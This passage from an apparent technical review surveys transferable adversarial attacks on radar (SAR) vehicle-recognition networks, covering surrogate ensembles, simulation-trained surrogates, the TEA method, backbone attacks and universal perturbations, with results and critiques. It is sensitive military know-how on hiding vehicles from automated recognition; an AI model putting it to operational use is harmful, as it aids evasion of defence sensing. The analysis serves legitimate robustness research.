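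Peng and colleagues introduced the speckle-variant attack (SVA) in 2022. It repeatedly rebuilds the speckle pattern while computing the perturbation, and a second module finds the vehicle and confines the perturbation to it.

Wan and colleagues combine a speckle transformation with two changes to the momentum attack. They model a chip as I = s × n, where s is the true reflectivity and n is the speckle. Before each gradient computation, with a probability of 0.5, they replace the chip x with

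ST(x) = [x̄ + b(x − x̄)] · n′.

The part in brackets is the Lee filter, a standard way to remove speckle. It pulls each pixel towards the mean x̄ by an amount that depends on the weight b. The factor n′ is new noise from a truncated exponential distribution, so the result is the same scene with different speckle.

The other two changes are not specific to radar. The first computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image, with a shorter lookahead in directions where the gradient has been erratic. The second steps in a direction that combines the newest gradient with the accumulated one, whereas the ordinary momentum attack uses only the accumulated one.

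With single surrogates, the full method raised the average success rate over the 90 pairs in the table from 22% to 38%. The best existing attack from the computer vision literature, variance tuning, reached 28%, about 10 points less than the full method. Variance tuning corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points. Input diversity, another existing attack, reached 27%.

Wan and colleagues also measured what each component contributes when the attacker averages the outputs of nine surrogates and attacks the tenth network. These results are averages over the ten victim networks.

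| Attack from nine surrogates | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain momentum | 54.4% |
| With the mixed step direction | 65.8% |
| With the look-ahead gradient as well | 71.9% |
| With the speckle transformation as well | 77.2% |

The speckle transformation accounts for about 5 of the 23 points gained, though it might have contributed more if the researchers had added it first, since such improvements often overlap. Most of the gain came from better optimisation that would apply equally to photographs. When Wan and colleagues applied the speckle transformation more often, success fell on the surrogates and rose on the victims, as one would expect if the transformation prevents the perturbation from fitting the surrogates too closely.

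The number of surrogates had a larger effect than any of these refinements. Using nine surrogates instead of one raised the plain momentum attack's success rate from 22% to 54%, well above what the full method achieved with one surrogate. Much of this benefit comes from avoiding a bad choice of surrogate. An attacker who knew the best single surrogate for each victim would have averaged 48.5%, and against ResNet18 the best single surrogate did better than all nine together (66% versus 52%). But an attacker without access to the victim cannot tell which surrogate is best.

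The same paper reports a repeat of the experiments on FUSAR-Ship, a collection of satellite images of ships at 1 to 2 m resolution, using four ship types and five networks. With four surrogates, the full method had an average success rate of 74% on the remaining network, and the speckle transformation contributed 9.5 points. This result is weak evidence, because the test set has only 86 images and the networks classified only 68 to 73% of them correctly before the attack. Each success rate is therefore based on about 60 images, and a single image changes it by 1.7 points.

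Later work has continued to vary the input. Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that combines within-class transformations with nonlinear fusion of images from different classes. Su and colleagues applied a composite of transformations to an ensemble of surrogates, and reported that it cut the victims' accuracy to an average of 9.0% over MSTAR and another radar dataset, MiniSAR. That was only 2.25 points better than the other methods they tested. Cleverer transformations may add little once an attacker uses several surrogates trained on the victim's own data.

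### A generator trained against an opponent

Du and colleagues instead use a Transferable Adversarial Network (TAN), in which a generator G learns to turn a clean chip x directly into an adversarial one, G(x). A second network, the attenuator A, learns to undo the attack by altering the image slightly, so G has to produce images that still fool the surrogate after A has altered them. Du and colleagues reason that a perturbation that survives these alterations is more likely to work on another network.

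Let p(·) be the probability that the surrogate gives to the true class. In an untargeted attack, the generator minimises

−¼ log(1 − p(G(x))) − ¼ log(1 − p(A(G(x)))) + ½ ‖G(x) − x‖₂.

The first term rewards fooling the surrogate, the second rewards fooling it after attenuation, and the third keeps the perturbation small. The attenuator minimises

−¼ log p(A(x)) − ¼ log p(A(G(x))) + ½ ‖A(x) − x‖₂,

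so it tries to restore the correct class to adversarial images without spoiling clean ones. The generator trains three times for each time the attenuator trains, because an attenuator that became too strong would leave the generator unable to improve.

The attenuator weakened the attack. Passing images through it raised the surrogates' accuracy on adversarial images from 2.7% to 28%, but lowered their accuracy on clean images from 97% to 86%.

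Across the 30 pairs of different networks, victims misclassified 86% of TAN's images, compared with 63% for the momentum attack and 69% for the best of the six iterative attacks. TAN helped most where the surrogate was poor. It raised the average success rate from 35% to 80% with ShuffleNet as the surrogate, but only from 81% to 91% with DenseNet121. Once trained, the generator needs about 2 milliseconds per image, compared with 4 to 109 milliseconds for the iterative attacks.

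The cause of this gain is uncertain because Du and colleagues compare TAN with iterative attacks but not with the same generator trained without an attenuator. Attacks from generators often transfer well without one, so training against the attenuator may account for only part of the improvement.

The perturbation limits also differ. The iterative attacks cap the change at each pixel, whereas TAN's loss penalises only the overall norm. The norms are similar, at about 3.4 for TAN and 3.6 for the momentum attack, but TAN can change some pixels much more than others, and Du and colleagues observe that its changes concentrate on the vehicle. A perturbation with a norm of 3.4 changes each pixel by 7/255 if it is spread evenly over the whole chip, but by 27/255 if it is confined to 1,000 pixels. Some of TAN's advantage may come from the lack of a per-pixel cap.

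### Between convolutional networks and vision transformers

All six networks in that comparison are convolutional. The table from Wan and colleagues gives a rough indication of whether attacks also transfer to and from transformers, which use attention to relate the patches of an image to one another. The plain momentum attack succeeded 25% of the time between two convolutional networks and 16% of the time between a convolutional network and a transformer, in either direction. Crossing between the two families therefore reduced an already low success rate by about a third.

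However, attacks transferred much better in one direction between the two transformers than in the other. Adversarial images made on MobileViTv2, which mixes convolution with attention, fooled PVTv2 52% of the time, but those made on PVTv2 fooled MobileViTv2 only 11% of the time.

The PVTv2 results also show that testing with a weak attack can make a network seem more resistant than it is. PVTv2 misclassified only 20% of the images from the plain momentum attack, slightly fewer than the average victim. With Wan and colleagues' full method, the rate rose to 46%, the second highest among the ten victims. When the attacker combined all nine other networks, PVTv2 misclassified 92% of the images, more than any other victim.

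*MAS-PD* (2025) presents an attack designed for transformer surrogates. The attack leaves out the part of the gradient that passes through the attention mechanism, presumably because the details of attention are specific to one network. It also adds momentum and drops a random selection of patches at every step, which worked better than using all the patches.

On MSTAR, adversarial images made on one transformer by this method fooled other transformers 68.8% of the time on average and convolutional networks 67.1% of the time, so they transferred almost equally well to both families. Four older attacks averaged no more than 50% on transformers and less than 40% on convolutional networks, evidently largely because they fit the surrogate's attention too closely. These figures cover only attacks that start from a transformer, so they don't show that convolutional networks and transformers have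 the same weaknesses in general.

### Making the victim choose a particular class

The results so far are for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack needs the surrogate's and victim's gradients to point towards the same wrong class, which is stricter than needing them to point away from the right one.

Du and colleagues measured both kinds of attack on the same six networks, with perturbations of similar size. For the targeted attacks, they tried each of the ten classes as the target and counted how often the victim network predicted it. The table shows their results averaged over the 30 pairs of different networks.

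| Attack | Any wrong class | The chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.6% | 10.0% |
| Momentum | 63.0% | 33.2% |
| Momentum with look-ahead and variance tuning | 68.8% | 31.9% |
| TAN | 86.0% | 63.7% |

The first row shows 10% because the chosen class is the true class for about a tenth of the images. If those images still count as successes after the attack, the momentum attack redirected about 26% of the other images to the chosen class, and TAN redirected about 60%. The momentum attack was thus less than half as likely to reach a chosen class as to cause an error of any kind.

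Targeted attacks also show a wider gap between surrogate and victim than untargeted attacks do. With ShuffleNet as the surrogate, the momentum attack made ShuffleNet give the chosen answer every time, but the other networks gave it only 16 to 19% of the time, not far above the 10% reached without an attack. The refinement that improved untargeted transfer made targeted transfer slightly worse, so an attack that does well at one task may not do well at the other.

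Lin and colleagues designed their shallow-feature attack (SFA) for the targeted case. They start from the idea that the early layers of different networks respond to similar things, such as outlines and texture, while the deeper layers differ more. The method works as follows:

1. It makes 30 copies of the chip and blanks out a random 30% of the pixels in each.
2. For each copy, it computes the gradient at the surrogate's first pooling layer, and it averages the 30 gradients. Features that matter only for one exact arrangement of pixels tend to cancel out.
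3. It multiplies the average gradient by the layer's output to obtain a map of the features that most affect the decision.
4. It changes the chip so that this map resembles the corresponding map for an image of the desired class. A second part of the loss moves the surrogate's output towards that class and away from the true one.

The attackers tried to get every vehicle classified as a BTR-60 transporter, which they consider less valuable than most of the other classes. They crafted the attacks on four surrogate networks and tested them on eight victim networks. Averaged over all surrogate-victim pairs and over one-step, multi-step and momentum versions, SVA succeeded 4.3% of the time, SFA 6.0% and the corresponding gradient attacks 3.1%. In the paper's detailed results, SFA's average is therefore 2.9 points above that of the gradient attacks, although the abstract gives 3.73. The highest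 success rate for any pair was 11.1%.

These rates are far below those of Du and colleagues, probably because the perturbation budget is so small. Lin and colleagues set ε to 1, which appears to mean one grey level out of 255. A perturbation that small is unlikely to make a network it was not made for assign the image to a particular class. SFA nearly doubles the success rate of its baseline, but the baseline almost always fails. Using all four surrogates together raised the average success rate by only about a percentage point.

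SFA's success varied with the class the attacker wanted the victim to predict. With AlexNet as the surrogate and VGG11 as the victim, it succeeded 11.5% of the time when that class was the BRDM-2 and 5.7% when it was the BTR-60 or BTR-70. Lin and colleagues suggest that the BTRs are harder to imitate because their plain rectangular shapes have few distinctive details. Some classes seem easier to reach than others whatever the attacker does, which fits the earlier observation that errors collect in a few classes.

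SFA also transferred to a support vector machine, which is not a neural network but a classifier that separates classes with boundaries placed as far as possible from the training examples. It gave the chosen answer for 19% of the images made with the multi-step version of SFA, compared with 11% for VGG11.

The 2025 paper on targeted attacks mentioned above proposes CL-TAA, which borrows a loss from contrastive learning, a way of training networks by comparing examples. In its usual form, the loss is

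−log [exp(s(a, q⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(a, qₖ)/τ)],

where s measures similarity, a is the output for the adversarial image, q⁺ is the output for a positive example, the qₖ are the outputs for all the examples compared, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. Minimising it makes the surrogate's output for the adversarial image resemble its output for the positive example and differ from its outputs for the negative ones. The attack therefore has to match a whole pattern of scores instead of only raising the score of one class, which might make it less dependent on the exact position of the surrogate's boundary. *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* reports a significant improvement in transfer. It also describes itself as the first work on transferable targeted attacks against SAR models, but both SFA and TAN addressed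 that problem in 2023.

### Does it help to perturb only the vehicle?

An opponent on the ground can alter the vehicle much more easily than the surrounding field, so many SAR attacks perturb only the vehicle's pixels. Kim and colleagues, at Korea University, tested how this restriction affects transfer. They used published outlines to divide each MSTAR chip into vehicle, shadow and background, then perturbed one region at a time with VGG16 as the surrogate. For each region, they kept 100 images per class that had fooled VGG16 and tested them on seven other convolutional networks.

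On average across four attacks, perturbing the background fooled the other networks 33.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the shadow and 4.9% for the vehicle. Perturbing the vehicle and shadow together worked better than perturbing either alone. For the two attacks with a fixed budget of 8/255, perturbing the whole chip had a success rate 61 percentage points higher than perturbing only the vehicle. The other two attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, transferred poorly whichever region they perturbed, and the same difference was only 2 points.

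Kim and colleagues conclude that an attack on the vehicle fits the surrogate too closely, because the vehicle holds most of the information that a network uses. But the vehicle perturbations may have transferred badly because they were weak. The regions differ greatly in size, and the experiment does not adjust for this. If a vehicle covers 400 of a chip's 16,384 pixels and the limit at each pixel is the same, the largest possible perturbation of the vehicle has less than a sixth of the norm of the largest perturbation of the whole chip. To match that norm, each vehicle pixel would have to change by 51/255 instead of 8/255.

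One of the paper's examples supports this reading. When Kim and colleagues perturbed only the vehicle in an image of a 2S1 howitzer, VGG16 classified it as a T-62 with a probability of just 58%. When they perturbed the whole image, the probability was 100%. AlexNet misclassified only the second version. An image that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the victim's, which lies somewhere else.

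Attacks on the background may also transfer well for a reason particular to MSTAR. If all eight networks learned to use the background clutter as a clue to the class, changing the clutter would mislead all of them. An attacker could not count on this outside the benchmark.

Du and colleagues report contrary evidence. *TAN* placed most of its perturbation on the vehicle without being instructed to, and it transferred better than attacks that covered the whole chip. Du and colleagues argue that disturbing the vehicle is more efficient because it holds the features that matter most for recognition. The two studies are compatible if transfer suffers because the perturbation loses strength. TAN could make larger changes to the vehicle's pixels to compensate for leaving other pixels unchanged, while the attacks that Kim and colleagues tested could not. A fair comparison would give each region the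 same total perturbation or change the same number of pixels in each.

*General Sparse Adversarial Attack Method for SAR Images Based on Keypoints* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) restricts the perturbation further, changing only selected points in the image. A keypoint detector chooses the points, and a generator decides how much to change them, within a limit on amplitude. Gao and colleagues report that the attack transferred better than existing attacks on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, the larger vehicle set, on which few methods have been tested for transfer. If so, an attack that changes only a small part of the image can still transfer, provided that the attacker chooses the points well and can change them enough.

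## What happens when the attacker lacks the training images?

Nearly all the radar attacks described so far began with a surrogate trained on the victim model's own training images. An attacker without those images has to train the surrogate on something else, and simulated images are the obvious choice because the attacker can make them. Peng and colleagues (2024) measured how much less successful attacks are when the surrogate is trained on simulated images.

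### From measured to simulated images

The experiment uses the SAMPLE dataset, which pairs each of its 1,345 measured images with a synthetic one. Peng and colleagues trained eleven victim models on the measured images. The models range in size from A-ConvNet, with 118,000 weights, to VGG-16, with 134 million, and include two vision transformers, Swin and ViT. Ten classified every measured image correctly, and the other misclassified 0.2%.

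The three surrogates, trained only on synthetic images, were a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network whose design borrows from Swin). They classified more than 99.9% of the synthetic images correctly, but only 66%, 58% and 46% of the measured images, respectively.

To attack a measured image, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to compute a perturbation on the image's synthetic twin, then adds it to the measured image. Computing the perturbation therefore requires neither the victim's training images nor the measured image itself.

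For comparison, Peng and colleagues used the measured ResNet-18 as a surrogate against the other ten victims and computed the perturbations on the measured images. The table gives average success rates for both settings, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Surrogate trained on measured images | Surrogate trained on synthetic images | Share of success lost |
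|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.9% | 25.0% | 52% |
| Translation-invariant gradients | 78.7% | 42.5% | 46% |
| CDA, a generator | 79.5% | 39.5% | 50% |
| BIA, a generator that disturbs middle layers | 79.0% | 41.1% | 48% |
| DF-UA, a universal perturbation | 47.5% | 28.2% | 41% |
| CS-UA, a universal perturbation | 48.0% | 25.7% | 46% |

Every attack lost between two-fifths and just over half of its success rate. The best result fell from about 80%, with CDA, to about 43%, with translation-invariant gradients. The attacks still did far better than random noise of the same size, which fooled the victims less than 0.2% of the time on average. The PGD averages cover slightly different sets of victims, because the measured ResNet-18 cannot count as a black-box victim of itself. Over the ten victims common to both averages, PGD's success rate fell from 51.9% to 25.5%.

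The comparison changes both the images used to train the surrogate and the image on which the attacker computes the perturbation. Most of the lost effectiveness probably comes from the change in the surrogate's training data, because the universal perturbations lost nearly as much as the other attacks. They are the same for every image, so they gain nothing from an exact copy of the image under attack.

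Blurring the gradient, as the translation-invariant attack does, helped a great deal in both settings, although it had not helped against undefended networks in the benchmark on photographs. It may be more useful here because it removes pixel-scale detail, much of which is speckle in a radar image.

Success rates also varied widely between victims. Training the ResNet-18 surrogate on synthetic instead of measured images cut PGD's success against MobileNetV2 from 55% to 11%, but did not reduce it against Swin or ConvNeXt. This surrogate fooled the ResNet-18 victim only 20% of the time, less often than the average victim, so sharing an architecture did not help. The ConvNeXt surrogate, by contrast, fooled the ConvNeXt and Swin victims 82% and 81% of the time, but the other nine victims only 30% of the time on average. An attacker whose surrogate happens to be similar to the victim may therefore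 lose little by training on simulated images, but cannot know this in advance.

### Improving a surrogate without seeing the victim

For an attack to transfer here, the surrogate's gradient on the synthetic image has to resemble the victim's gradient on the measured image. Peng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients for all 1,345 image pairs and averaged it over the eleven victims. The similarity was small but positive for most pairs, and even slight agreement adds up over thousands of pixels.

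An attacker cannot compute this similarity because it requires the victim model and the measured images. In the transferability estimation attack (TEA), Peng and colleagues split the mismatch into a difference between images and a difference between networks, and look for something the attacker can compute in place of each.

For the difference between images, the stand-in for a measured image is the synthetic image x with Gaussian noise n added. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 grey levels, so it is much larger than the perturbation budget. The attacker fine-tunes the surrogate for 20 passes through the data to minimise

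L_CE(x) − λ · cos(g(x), g(x + n)),

where L_CE is the usual classification loss, g is the surrogate's gradient with respect to the image, and λ, set to 1, weights the two terms. The surrogate learns to keep its gradient pointing the same way when the image changes. If a measured image differs from its twin roughly as a noisy copy would, the gradient will also be useful on the measured image.

In the second stage, the attacker freezes the weights and makes the network smoother. Most networks use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so has a sharp corner there. TEA replaces it with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), which rounds the corner off, and more so for small β. TEA also multiplies the output of each residual block's learned branch by a factor ξ between 0 and 1. The attacker searches for the β and ξ that maximise

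½ [cos(g\*(x), g\*(x + n)) + cos(g\*(x), g(x))],

where g\* is the gradient after these changes and g the gradient before them. The second term is the stand-in for the difference between networks. It stops the search from choosing a very smooth network that has lost what it learned about vehicles.

With PGD and the ResNet-18 surrogate, TEA raised the average success rate from 25.0% to 47.4%. Fine-tuning alone brought it to 35.1%. A search that used only the first cosine term added another 3.7 points, and including the second term added 8.6 more. The best of seven existing methods for improving a surrogate reached 32.1%, and the one that trains the surrogate to be slightly robust reached 30.5%.

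The table shows how unevenly the gain fell across the victims.

| Victim | Surrogate trained on measured images | Surrogate trained on synthetic images | Synthetic images and TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 51.5% | 22.1% | 44.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 53.1% | 18.6% | 29.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 55.3% | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| RegNet | 57.0% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 60.2% | 17.3% | 54.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.9% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
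| ResNet-18 | (white-box) | 19.9% | 35.6% |
| Swin | 28.6% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 42.0% | 44.3% | 67.6% |
| ViT | 60.5% | 32.9% | 62.0% |
| VGG-16 | 48.7% | 21.5% | 49.1% |

TEA tripled the success rate against EfficientNet-B0 but barely changed it against DenseNet-121. It also raised the success rate with the other surrogates, from 17.6% to 46.1% for ResNet-34 and from 39.0% to 52.7% for ConvNeXt.

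These results come close to those of PGD with measured images, as Peng and colleagues point out, but an attacker with measured images would use a stronger attack. With translation-invariant gradients, the improved ResNet-18 reached 56.2%, compared with 78.7% for a surrogate trained on measured images. TEA therefore closed a little over a third of the gap for this stronger attack. The headline figure also depends somewhat on the training run, since the average over five runs was 45.2%.

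The estimate itself may be as useful to an attacker as the attack. Peng and colleagues drew 100 random settings of β and ξ and compared the score from the formula above with the actual average success rate. The correlation was 0.85 for the original ResNet-18 and 0.94 for the fine-tuned one, so an attacker can rank versions of one surrogate without testing them on a victim. The test did not examine whether the score can also rank different architectures.

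*Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025), a follow-up from Northwestern Polytechnical University, keeps both stages and adds one between them. The added stage fine-tunes the surrogate on a more uniform set of substitute images to smooth its decision boundary. The paper reports better transfer than existing methods.

### The best recogniser was the worst surrogate

Peng and colleagues used five versions of the synthetic-trained ResNet-18 to test whether a surrogate that recognises measured vehicles well is also a good base for an attack, as might be expected if it has learned much the same things as the victim. Two versions used techniques known to help simulation-trained networks recognise real images: adding noise to the training images, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

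| Version of the surrogate | Accuracy on measured images | Average success rate of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5% | 25.0% |
| Trained with added noise | 90.9% | 17.6% |
| Trained with dropout | 81.1% | 20.9% |
| First stage of TEA | 77.4% | 36.2% |
| Both stages of TEA | 46.8% | 45.2% |

Transfer was worst for the version that recognised measured images most accurately and best for the least accurate version. Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar with photographs. But the first stage of TEA improved both accuracy and transfer, so higher accuracy does not always come with worse transfer. The pattern also fails across architectures. ResNet-34 was less accurate than ResNet-18 and also transferred less well, so accuracy is best treated as uninformative about transfer.

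The versions in the second and fourth rows both used noisy copies of the same images, but for different purposes. Training with added noise teaches the network to classify noisy images correctly, while TEA teaches it to keep the same gradient direction. Transfer depends on keeping that direction, which a network can fail to do even if it classifies noisy images correctly.

An attacker who used a few real images, say from a captured system, to choose the most accurate surrogate would have chosen the worst of these five. Defenders, in turn, might underestimate an opponent who has only a simulator, because networks trained on simulations often recognise real vehicles poorly. The most dangerous surrogate in this experiment was itself inaccurate, misclassifying more than half of the measured images.

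### What the attacker still had

Peng and colleagues withheld the measured images from the attacker, but the attacker still had a lot of information about the victims' data. For every image under attack, the attacker had a simulation of the same vehicle in the same pose. The surrogate also had the same ten classes as the victims. Both sides trained on all 1,345 pairs, the surrogate on the simulated images and the victims on the measured ones, so the surrogate's training set contained a simulated copy of every image in the victims' training set.

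The simulations were also unusually faithful, and Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, criticise SAMPLE as a test of recognition for this reason. Its makers matched their simulation models to the exact vehicles that the radar had imaged. They also shifted each measured image to align the vehicle with its synthetic counterpart, which requires having both images and already knowing the class.

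The alignment could matter even more for an attack than for recognition, because a perturbation is a pattern of brighter and darker pixels computed for particular places on the vehicle. If the recogniser crops its chip a few pixels to one side, a pattern written into the image file no longer falls on those places. Peng and colleagues' attacker did not face this problem.

An attacker is more likely to have such detailed models than a defender, because the attacker owns the vehicles to be hidden, while the defender has to simulate other people's. But a surrogate also needs to cover other classes, and the attacker may know those vehicles less well.

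Testing the victims on their own training images makes the results harder to interpret. Networks usually separate their training images by wider margins than new ones, which would make the attack look weaker than it is. But the victims trained on very few images, without random shifts or other alterations, and may be more fragile than a carefully trained recogniser. The test could therefore understate or overstate the attack's strength.

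Peng and colleagues relaxed one of these conditions by training the surrogates on a random 70% of the synthetic images and the victims on a random 70% of the measured ones. Transfer fell, although TEA still improved it. The mismatch was mild, because everything else stayed the same, including the vehicles and the range of angles. If the two subsets were drawn independently, about 70% of a victim's training images would also still have had a synthetic counterpart in the surrogate's training set.

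They also degraded the synthetic images, either by adding speckle or by blurring them with a median filter. TEA's success rate changed little and even rose slightly. They infer that the positions and strengths of the vehicle's reflections matter more than fine image quality. If so, an attacker could use a cruder simulator. But speckle and blur leave the vehicle's shape intact, so this test doesn't show whether the attack would tolerate errors in the simulated shape, such as a turret pointing the wrong way.

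### Simulations made without the original vehicles

Camus and colleagues simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles from models they found on the internet, using MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry. The work took two weeks on two ordinary personal computers. Their ZIL-131 truck was 40 cm too long, the bulldozer's blade was raised instead of resting on the ground, and the T-72's turret pointed in a different direction from the real one. Errors of this kind greatly impair recognition.

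They then trained a ResNet-18 with ten methods from earlier work on SAMPLE and tested it on real MSTAR images. The table shows the plain method, the one that had done best on SAMPLE, and the one that did best on the new simulations. With ten classes, random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Training method | SAMPLE | New simulations | New simulations with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
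| Plain | 63.8% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.1% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |

The last column adds random shifts of up to five pixels to the training images. The shifts nearly doubled the plain method's accuracy, so part of SAMPLE's advantage came from its alignment. Inaccurate vehicle models can account for only part of the remaining gap, because MSTAR covers every azimuth while SAMPLE covers only 70°, and the two sets share only half their classes.

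Better training recovered much of the loss. Camus and colleagues reached 75% accuracy by combining adversarial training with heavy random variation of the simulated images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reached almost 88% on MSTAR by training on images from two simulators that use different physical approximations.

These studies show that a simulation made from public models differs from real images far more than SAMPLE's simulations do. They don't measure attacks, however, and the SAMPLE results suggest that accuracy is not a reliable guide to transfer. An attacker using such a simulation would probably do worse than the 25% reported by Peng and colleagues, or 47% with TEA, but no one appears to have measured how much worse. Adversarial training might help this attacker both by compensating for inaccurate simulations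 and by making the surrogate smoother.

### Other radars, class lists and training sets

There is little evidence on other kinds of mismatch. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews transfer attacks on SAR recognisers and notes that attacks may transfer less well when the surrogate and the victim have different training data. The only responses it cites are TEA and a 2026 attack that diversifies the surrogate's inputs and features. Peng and colleagues leave mismatches in the imaging algorithm, viewing geometry and object categories to future work.

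Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a surrogate on images from one radar and attacks a vehicle recogniser built for another, or one that crosses frequency bands. Such a test would show how precisely an attacker needs to know the sensor's properties. Camus and colleagues could copy the MSTAR radar's resolution, pixel spacing and noise level, and the weighting its processor applies to suppress false echoes around bright points. An attacker could measure the frequency and bandwidth from the radar's pulses, but not the weighting or the conversion to grey levels, which are applied in software after the echoes arrive. Both affect how bright a reflector looks next to its neighbours, and hence which pixels the surrogate's gradient picks out.

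The tests also don't include one where the attacker and the target model have separate training sets. The closest test used 70% subsets, but both sides drew on the same collection. A stricter test would use different individual vehicles of each type, imaged at another site on another day.

The main radar evidence on surrogates and victims with different class lists is the 2022 universal attack that Peng and colleagues built from SARSIM, whose vehicles are not the ten in MSTAR. Image-specific attacks of the kind discussed here are harder, because PGD raises the loss for the true class and the surrogate must therefore have that class among its outputs. An attacker can always include the vehicle to be hidden, but must guess which other classes the victim might confuse it with. A surrogate that separates a T-72 from trucks may have quite different gradients from a victim that separates it from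 a T-62.

### Surrogates built from public foundation models

The attacker may also benefit from how the defender builds the recogniser. Labelled radar images are scarce, so the defender has good reason to fine-tune a large public network such as SARATR-X, as Shaya did. The attacker can download the same network. The attack then falls between the white-box and black-box cases, because the attacker has the recogniser's initial weights but not its final ones.

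No published test of this on SAR target recognisers has come to light, but several studies have tried it with other images. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, fine-tuned 352 classifiers of ordinary photographs from 21 public backbones, the pretrained networks that supply a classifier's features. They then compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogates and victims that shared a backbone. They also tried an attack that needs no surrogate classifier at all. If B(x) is the backbone's output for image x, the attacker uses PGD to maximise

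1 − cos(B(x), B(x + δ)).

The attack pushes the features of the altered image as far as possible from those of the original. It uses no labels, so the attacker does not need to know the classes the victim model uses.

On average, this attack did at least as well as one from a surrogate with the same backbone, training data and settings as the victim but different final weights. It also did better than a query attack, but that comparison favors this attack because the query attack was limited to ten queries per image.

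Attacks built on surrogate classifiers weakened most when the attacker did not know whether the developer had retrained the whole network or only its last layers. They weakened second most when the attacker did not know the fine-tuning dataset, and therefore the class list. Surrogate attacks came close to white-box success when the developer had retrained only the last layers, but were much weaker when the developer had retrained the whole network. Arakelyan and colleagues report, however, that attacking the backbone alone remained effective in both cases.

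*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that classify aerial and satellite photographs. Its perturbations are computed to strongly activate chosen neurons in a public network trained on everyday photographs, without any information about the victims' classes or training images. The stronger version, which activates a group of neurons, cut the accuracy of fine-tuned victims by 48% on the UCM scene dataset and by 60% on AID. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) gives the attacker the same access but a harder task, because the attack succeeds only if the victim outputs the label the attacker intended.

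A shared starting point doesn't always help much. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) examines networks that compare two images of a place and label what has changed. Two of them, CPGNet and BGSNet, have the same type of encoder, the part that extracts features. Attacks transferred better between these two than between most unrelated networks, but the rate was only 26.6% from CPGNet to BGSNet and 12.8% in the other direction.

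A model adapted from SARATR-X could fall anywhere in this range, depending largely on how many of the public weights the developer retrains. Radar may need more retraining than photography, since a new sensor changes the speckle and the grey scale as well as the objects. An attacker could try the backbone attack with very little effort, because it requires neither a simulator of the victim's radar nor a list of its classes, though it does require a fair idea of the image under attack.

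## Can one fixed perturbation fool many images and many networks?

Most of the attacks described so far start from the image under attack or a simulation of it. But an attacker on the ground may not know when the radar will pass or from which side it will image the vehicle. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to whatever image the radar produces.

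Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea for photographs. If k(x) is the class that a network gives to image x, they look for one perturbation δ such that

|δᵢⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel (i, j), and P(k(x + δ) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − η.

The probability is over all images the network might receive, and η is the share of images on which the attacker accepts failure. This definition counts any change in the network's answer as a success, whereas the success rate defined earlier counts wrong answers. The two agree if every test image was classified correctly before the attack.

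An attacker needs few images to compute such a pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and it changed GoogLeNet's classification of more than 30% of new photographs. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later method exceeded 60% with only 64 images.

A defender who records a reused pattern can train a network against it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network called VGG-F on images carrying ten such patterns, then computed a new pattern for the fine-tuned network. The new pattern fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. The defence helped only a little because many different patterns work. When five patterns were computed for GoogLeNet from the same images in different orders, no two of them had a cosine similarity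 above 0.1.

### Four ways to compute the pattern

The linear estimate used earlier for transfer between networks also applies to transfer between images. A fixed δ raises the loss on image x by about Σᵢ gᵢ(x) δᵢ, where g(x) is the gradient of the loss at x. An image-specific attack can match the sign of every component of g(x), while a universal perturbation has to align reasonably well with the gradients of many images.

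DeepFool-UAP, the original algorithm, builds the pattern one image at a time:

1. Start with δ = 0 and take the first image.
2. If the network's answer on x + δ is still the same as on x, find the smallest extra change r that alters the answer.
3. Replace δ with δ + r and clip every pixel to the budget.
4. Go on to the next image, and pass through the whole set repeatedly until δ fools the network on the desired share of images.

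The second step uses DeepFool, an image-specific attack that treats the nearest class boundary as flat and steps just across it. The process is slow because it solves a separate problem for each image, and a change made for one image can stop the perturbation from fooling an earlier one.

DF-UAP treats the pattern like the weights of a network. The attacker freezes the surrogate, takes a small batch B of images and adjusts δ to raise their average loss:

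maximise (1/|B|) Σ L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢⱼ| ≤ ε.

The attacker adjusts δ with an ordinary training algorithm such as Adam and clips δ after each step. Averaging the gradient over the batch cancels the parts specific to one image.

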